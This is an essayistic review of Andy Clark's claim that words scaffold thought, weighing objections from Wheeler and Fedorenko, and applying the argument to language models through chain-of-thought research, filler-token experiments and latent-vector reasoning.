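Clark finds support in research on gesture. People working on a problem may express one idea in gesture and another in speech, and such conflicts seem to help them make progress. That would be surprising if people used speech and gesture only to report conclusions they had already reached. It shows that several processes contribute to reasoning, though one of them might still control the others. Clark calls this part of his account non-essential, and he seems right, since a person can choose her words deliberately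 and still discover, on hearing them, that she was wrong.

### When the words are silent

Much of the speech in these examples is silent, which raises a difficulty for Clark's argument because it began from words as physical things outside the brain, like a spade or a sheet of paper. Wheeler asks how much of the argument still holds when the words are only in someone's head.

Clark first uses a robot to show what outside support can do. The robot, which Inman Harvey and colleagues developed by simulated evolution, had to approach a white triangle on a wall and avoid a white rectangle. The evolved design used two light sensors where an engineer might have used a map of the room. The sensors were placed so that the triangle's sloping edge produced a low reading in one and a high reading in the other. The robot drove forward when it got this pair of readings and otherwise turned. It could rely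 on the real triangle instead of an inner model of one, but its method worked only when the triangle was there.

Wheeler thinks written and spoken language can support a brain in the same way, by supplying the structure of a sentence so that the brain need not copy it. But silent speech raises the problem he found in mental arithmetic, because the brain needs inner stand-ins for the missing words. It must therefore contain representations organised like language, which Clark's account was meant to avoid.

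It would not help Clark to point out that these stand-ins consist of ordinary neural activity, because Fodor could say the same about Mentalese. The dispute therefore has to be about how the activity is organised. But Wheeler doesn't side with Fodor, since he thinks people may learn the stand-ins.

Clark's answer relies on the shallow inner images of words that he allowed for in 2006, though he doesn't present it as a reply to Wheeler. An imagined sentence keeps the sounds and their order, much as a remembered tune keeps its notes. In a note to *Material Symbols*, he says that learning language need not reorganise the brain's coding more deeply than learning to swim or play volleyball does. The word's location doesn't matter, as long as the brain uses a copy of the public word alongside its other resources.

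This deals with the sounds better than with the grammar. Someone who imagines the phrase "old men and women" has the words in order, but the order doesn't settle whether the women are old. If she knows which is meant, her brain must represent more than a string of sounds. The same is true when she hears the phrase, because the air carries only the sounds. So Wheeler's problem seems to arise for spoken language as well as for silent speech. Clark can reasonably say that whatever interprets a heard sentence also interprets an imagined one, but he then has to explain how a pattern-completing brain handles grammar in either case.

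Clark left several questions open in 2006. He asked how talking to oneself could improve reasoning in ways beyond helping memory, and how far his account requires giving up the idea of a central executive. He also asked, citing Wheeler, whether silent speech uses the same resources as speech aloud.

### Reasoning when the language areas are quiet

A more recent challenge comes from neuroscience. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that language and thought can each occur without the other. Researchers can locate a person's language areas by comparing her brain activity when she reads sentences and when she reads strings of nonsense words. They then measure the same areas during another task, such as arithmetic. According to The New York Times (2024), the language areas stayed quiet during the other tasks Fedorenko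 tried.

People with aphasia provide the other main evidence. Some who struggle with words and grammar can still do algebra and play chess. After seeing 123 followed by 321, they can work out that 456 should be followed by 654.

Fedorenko and her colleagues also point to features of language that help a message get through when the listener is distracted or the room is noisy. Fedorenko told MIT News (2024) that such features would be irrelevant if language were mainly a tool for inner thought. This argument does little to weaken Clark's view, because he thinks language is useful for thinking partly because it has to work for communication. The same features may also help people hold on to a thought when their attention wanders.

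The linguist Noam Chomsky is among those who reject Fedorenko's conclusion, and Watumull (2024) replied to it directly in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*. But Chomsky holds that language is fundamentally an inner system for thought and only secondarily a means of communication. Clark starts from public words that people learn and then use to guide their own thinking, so evidence that refuted Chomsky's view would not necessarily refute Clark's.

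The evidence from aphasia does little to challenge Clark's claim about learning, because these patients had used language for years before their injuries. Varley and Siegal's *Evidence for Cognition Without Grammar* (2000) describes a man with severe aphasia who could still pass tests of false belief. The Nicaraguan signers, by contrast, failed such a test until their language developed. Both results make sense if language helps people acquire an ability that later works without it. Studies of adults who have already learned a language can't establish the conclusion, reported by MIT News, that language reflects the sophistication of human thought without giving rise to it. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2025) gives learning through language a central place.

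The challenge to Clark's claim about moment-to-moment thinking is more serious. If the language areas show little activity while people do arithmetic, they are probably not reasoning in full sentences. The man who passed the false-belief tests also shows that an adult can think about another person's thoughts with very little grammar. Such thinking does not seem to always need sentences as it happens.

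Clark's claims about shallow images of words are harder to test in this way. The language areas that Fedorenko studies handle words and grammar, but an imagined "ninety-eight" might depend mostly on the separate areas that process speech sounds or control the mouth. Many of the tasks given to patients also leave material symbols in view, such as written numerals or chess pieces. English speakers resorted to estimating quantities when another task occupied their verbal abilities, which suggests that some exact thinking uses words while it is happening.

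This evidence leaves Clark's examples of self-criticism largely untested, because people can solve a sum or a chess problem without looking for flaws in their own reasoning. A closer test would be to have people look for mistakes in their own arguments, with and without a task that prevents silent speech. If that task affected their performance no more than an equally demanding non-verbal one, Clark would have to treat sentences mainly as a way of learning to reflect, and much less as part of reflection itself.

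## What the argument implies for systems trained mainly on language

People perceive and act for about a year before they can talk, whereas a language model starts with text. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast amount of writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. If words do as much for thought as Clark believes, such a system might gain a great deal from them, but it might also lack abilities that words build on, which people may develop by perceiving and acting.

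Clark has written about language models, but mostly about the fact that they don't act or have bodies. Others have applied his argument about words to these models. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner goes through the six uses of language in Clark's 1998 chapter and argues that they carry over to artificial networks, which face many of the same problems as brains.

### What Clark has said about AI

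Clark's TIME essay *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024) starts by noting that brains and language models both learn to make predictions. But a brain predicts what its senses will report, and does so in order to choose actions. A creature that acts needs to distinguish causes from things that merely occur together. Clark has often seen his cat and his furniture together, although neither causes the other, while treading on the cat's tail does cause a scratch.

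Clark thinks writing gives AI "a real window onto our world", because it describes how things look, taste and sound. He therefore thinks it is too quick to conclude that a language model only models text. But writing's record of action is only "a kind of verbal fossil trail", made up of descriptions of what people did and what happened next. He compares a language model to someone who has a huge library of past experiments but cannot run any.

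*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which Clark also co-wrote, makes a more general case. A living thing has to predict and control how its actions will affect its senses, so it constantly tests its model of the world. The paper argues that this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and that generative AI, whose models are passive, doesn't do it. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), another paper Clark co-wrote, also describes language models' learning as passive. It takes no position on whether the models are cognitive systems, and it allows that later ones may differ.

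Part of this argument is out of date, because models now search the web, run programs and respond to the results. They can therefore run some experiments, at least on a computer. The premise that language models cannot intervene no longer holds, though it is still an open question whether understanding requires intervention. Running a program is still a poor substitute for learning by handling things, as people do.

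Tools don't affect Clark's separate point about survival. People feel thirst before they run dangerously short of water, and some of their predictions matter to them because those predictions help keep them alive. A model can run a thousand experiments without anything like survival at stake. Clark doesn't rule out that future systems might have such stakes, and he ends the essay by saying that none of the missing features is obviously off-limits.

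Clark has also considered whether machines can have extended minds. In a 2023 book, he used the term "extended computing" systems for neural networks that consult an external store, such as a map of the London Underground. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) quotes that passage and examines "Digital Andy", a system the three built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. It combines a language model with a database of nearly a million words from his publications. For each question, a separate program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's input. The model could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when it was given paragraphs from the database.

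The passages served as scaffolding, but Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, because the separate program starts the search. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the model only receives what the program gives it. A footnote attributes this view to Smart, the lead author, and says that the authors do not all agree about it, so it may not be Clark's. The objection also doesn't apply to models that start their own searches, as many now do. The paper ends with several open questions, including what language contributes when people and machines draw on their surroundings.

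Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) is about the people who use these systems. He writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", a claim about humans that doesn't address how the machines themselves use words.

### A scaffold without its usual base

Clark holds that language came to fit brains that could already do a great deal, much as scissors are shaped to fit a hand. If so, a system that learns only from text has acquired language without being the kind of creature that language developed to support.

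Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a stronger conclusion from a different starting point. They belong to the enactive school, which understands minds through the activity of living bodies. They argue that language is something people do, and that those who credit language models with human linguistic abilities mistakenly assume that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that written data contain everything essential to it. A candidate at a job interview is answering another person, in a situation that limits what either of them can say, and may not get the job. Birhane and McGann call these features embodiment, participation and precariousness, and find none of them in language models. They think the simplest real case of language is more like playing with a baby who can't yet talk than producing a grammatical sentence.

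They make a good case that models do not take part in conversation as people do. But this doesn't settle the question Clark's argument raises, which is how much a system can work out by using words. A model that can summarise a long document or write a working program gets considerable use out of language, whether or not it counts as a participant in conversation.

The missing base should matter more for some of Clark's uses of words than for others. A numeral helped Sheba, the chimpanzee, because it took the place of sweets she could not resist. A model that has only ever processed text has no sweets in front of it, so the numeral has nothing to free it from. Similarly, Clark's hybrid thought of 98 combines the number word with a rough sense of quantity that people have before they learn to count. A model would have to get that rough sense from text as well. (Many current models also process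 images, and a label might simplify a picture for them much as it does for a person.)

Anchoring requires only a system whose states shift with context, and symbols that bring it back to roughly the same state each time. Clark took this idea from Elman's networks, which learned by predicting the next word, as language models do. Of all his claims about words, this one applies most directly to language models.

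Buckner agrees that a language model on its own lacks too much to be an agent. He has in mind earlier models such as GPT-3, which had no lasting memories or stable goals. Such a model might answer an insult angrily, but if the user deleted the insult, no trace of the anger remained. He proposes using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system, with other components to perceive, remember and act.

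One of Clark's examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system that Google researchers described in 2022. One component described the scene in English, another reported whether the last action had worked, and a language model read both reports and wrote the next step. When a block proved too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one. The words directed the next action and kept a plan going, which is much of what Clark says inner speech does. But the design fits his account less well in another respect, because the components worked together by translating everything into English, whereas Clark thinks words can combine with non-verbal representations without any common code.

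### What a learner can recover from text

A more hopeful inference is that a system's lack of a body matters less because generations of people with bodies have already put much of what they learned into words. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that very few people could invent words for exact numbers, yet almost everyone learns them easily once they exist. A vocabulary holds thousands of such distinctions, which earlier speakers found worth making. They argue that a powerful enough learner trained to predict text will recover these distinctions, along with much of what people know about causes and how things look.

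Rothschild (2025) argues that language makes reasoning about many different subjects manageable because someone has already removed most of the irrelevant detail. *Language and Thought*, where the argument appears, cites Clark's 2006 paper among works that make language central to human thought. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, the basic units of computer storage, while fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also records the thief's coat and the light on the pavement, which the message leaves out. A network that learns from video has to discover that these details hardly matter.

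His main evidence is that the only AI systems able to reason well across many subjects have had extensive training on language. He was writing about models of GPT-4's generation, so the trouble he reports with mathematics and long arguments applies to those earlier models. He says a system without any language training would prove him wrong if it continued videos in ways that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims, or learned new games as quickly as people do.

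The comparison is suggestive, but systems that use language differ from the others in many ways, including what their developers wanted them to do. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other material. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about what others think.

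The inference also bears on Fodor's argument that anyone who learns a language must already have an inner code. Rothschild replies that language models start without such a code and learn to reason with language. If so, Fodor's argument that the code must be innate fails. A defender of Fodor could say that the models produce sentences without having the concepts, but this gets harder to maintain as the models solve more problems that seem to require those concepts.

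The pure translation view could still be correct. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does its internal processing on vectors. Perhaps training gives it a Mentalese of its own. It could then recover every distinction in the dictionary without words playing any part in its thinking after they are converted. Rothschild is also cautious in drawing conclusions about people, who encounter far less text than a model does and have senses and innate abilities that it lacks.

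### Written reasoning

When a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, it keeps using those words as it works on the problem. Lupyan and colleagues liken this to inner speech and note that it improves performance on many tasks, though not all. Working with pencil and paper is at least as close a comparison, because the model has to write each token and then read it back.

Most language models are transformers, a kind of network with a fixed number of layers. To choose a token, the network passes the text so far up through its layers. Each layer works on every position at once, and can use what the layer below computed at that position and earlier ones. The network then adds the chosen token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer, with the new token as part of its input. The result of one pass can therefore become the starting point of the next, like the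 282 that someone writes down in the middle of a long multiplication.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the model reads a long list of swaps between cups. If it has to answer immediately, it has the same number of layers for a thousand swaps as for ten. If it can write, it can note where the ball is after each swap and read that back before working out the next, so no step is harder than following a single swap.

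Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much difference such steps make. On standard assumptions about computation, a transformer that answers without writing any steps cannot solve problems like the cups problem for lists of every length. A few steps help only a little. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, the transformer can do anything a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including keeping track of the ball. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way. Computer scientists usually treat these problems as the feasible ones.

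The proof concerns what a network could do with the right connections, which training may not find. Even so, it strongly supports the 1986 account of pencil and paper for one kind of machine. A system that works in parallel, and can do only a limited amount at each step, can compute more by writing down a result and reading it back. Buckner connects this with Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote that account and hoped that a network could run a slow, step-by-step rule follower on top of its fast pattern completion. A model that writes one token at a time seems well suited to this.

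An early experiment that Buckner describes shows how large the gain could be. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. In 2023, GPT-4 succeeded 7.3 per cent of the time on its own and 74 per cent of the time with a program called Tree of Thoughts, which had it write out several partial solutions, judge which could still work, and continue from those.

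### Whether the words matter as words

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof doesn't depend on English, since the model could record the ball's position with any mark it can read back. The proof is compatible with Clark's view that language helps us think as a pencil does, by letting us record things. But his claim that words contribute something *as words* needs different evidence, and researchers have tested it by removing the words.

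Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the written steps with rows of dots. They trained small transformers to decide, for example, whether any three items in a list added up to zero. The networks could solve harder cases when they produced dots before answering. Each dot, though meaningless, gives the network another position at which to work, so it can check more combinations at the same time. But the network can't use the dots to build one result on another, because the next dot is the same whatever it has just computed. Dots would therefore be little help with a long list of swaps.

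The networks learned to use the filler dots only after specially designed training. Commercial models of the time had gained nothing from such filler, so any benefit they got from written reasoning presumably depended on the content of the steps. This gives Clark some support, but a defender of pure translation could accept it too, since the content of a step might be all that matters about it.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) had a language model work through intermediate steps without words. Instead of selecting a token, the model fed the vector from its top layer back in as its next input. They used GPT-2, a small and already old model. On school mathematics problems, it did worse with vectors than with written steps, scoring about 34 per cent against 43. On a logic task that required planning, it did better with vectors,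 scoring 97 per cent against about 78. The researchers suggest that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written word commits the model to one.

This challenges the claim that words are needed while reasoning is under way. But the researchers first trained the network with written steps, then replaced these with vectors a few at a time. Without this gradual training, the network did no better than one that answered immediately. The network is somewhat like a chess player who reminds herself not to bring her queen out early and eventually no longer needs the reminder.

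Committing to a word may also have advantages that short problems don't reveal. A token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so "left" enters the network as the same input whatever probability the model gave it, whereas a vector carries every small variation into the next step. If anchoring matters for machines, written tokens should perform better relative to vectors as chains of reasoning get longer. Arbitrary symbols should show the same effect as English words, provided the model has had as much practice with them. If vectors worked equally well over thousands of steps, the loop would explain the benefit rather than anchoring.

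A model can also do some reasoning without writing anything down. It may be able to follow a short list of swaps within its layers, but any fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough list. In these cases the model resembles the people with aphasia who could still calculate or reason about beliefs. For both, language may have mattered more for acquiring the ability than for using it.

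Wheeler's objection about silent speech applies here too. If a model doesn't write the intermediate steps, something inside it must stand in for them. Wheeler thought people might learn such stand-ins instead of being born with them, and a language model can only get them by learning. But the vectors in Hao's experiment could apparently hold several possible next steps at once, which no single sentence does. A stand-in learned from language therefore need not be much like language.
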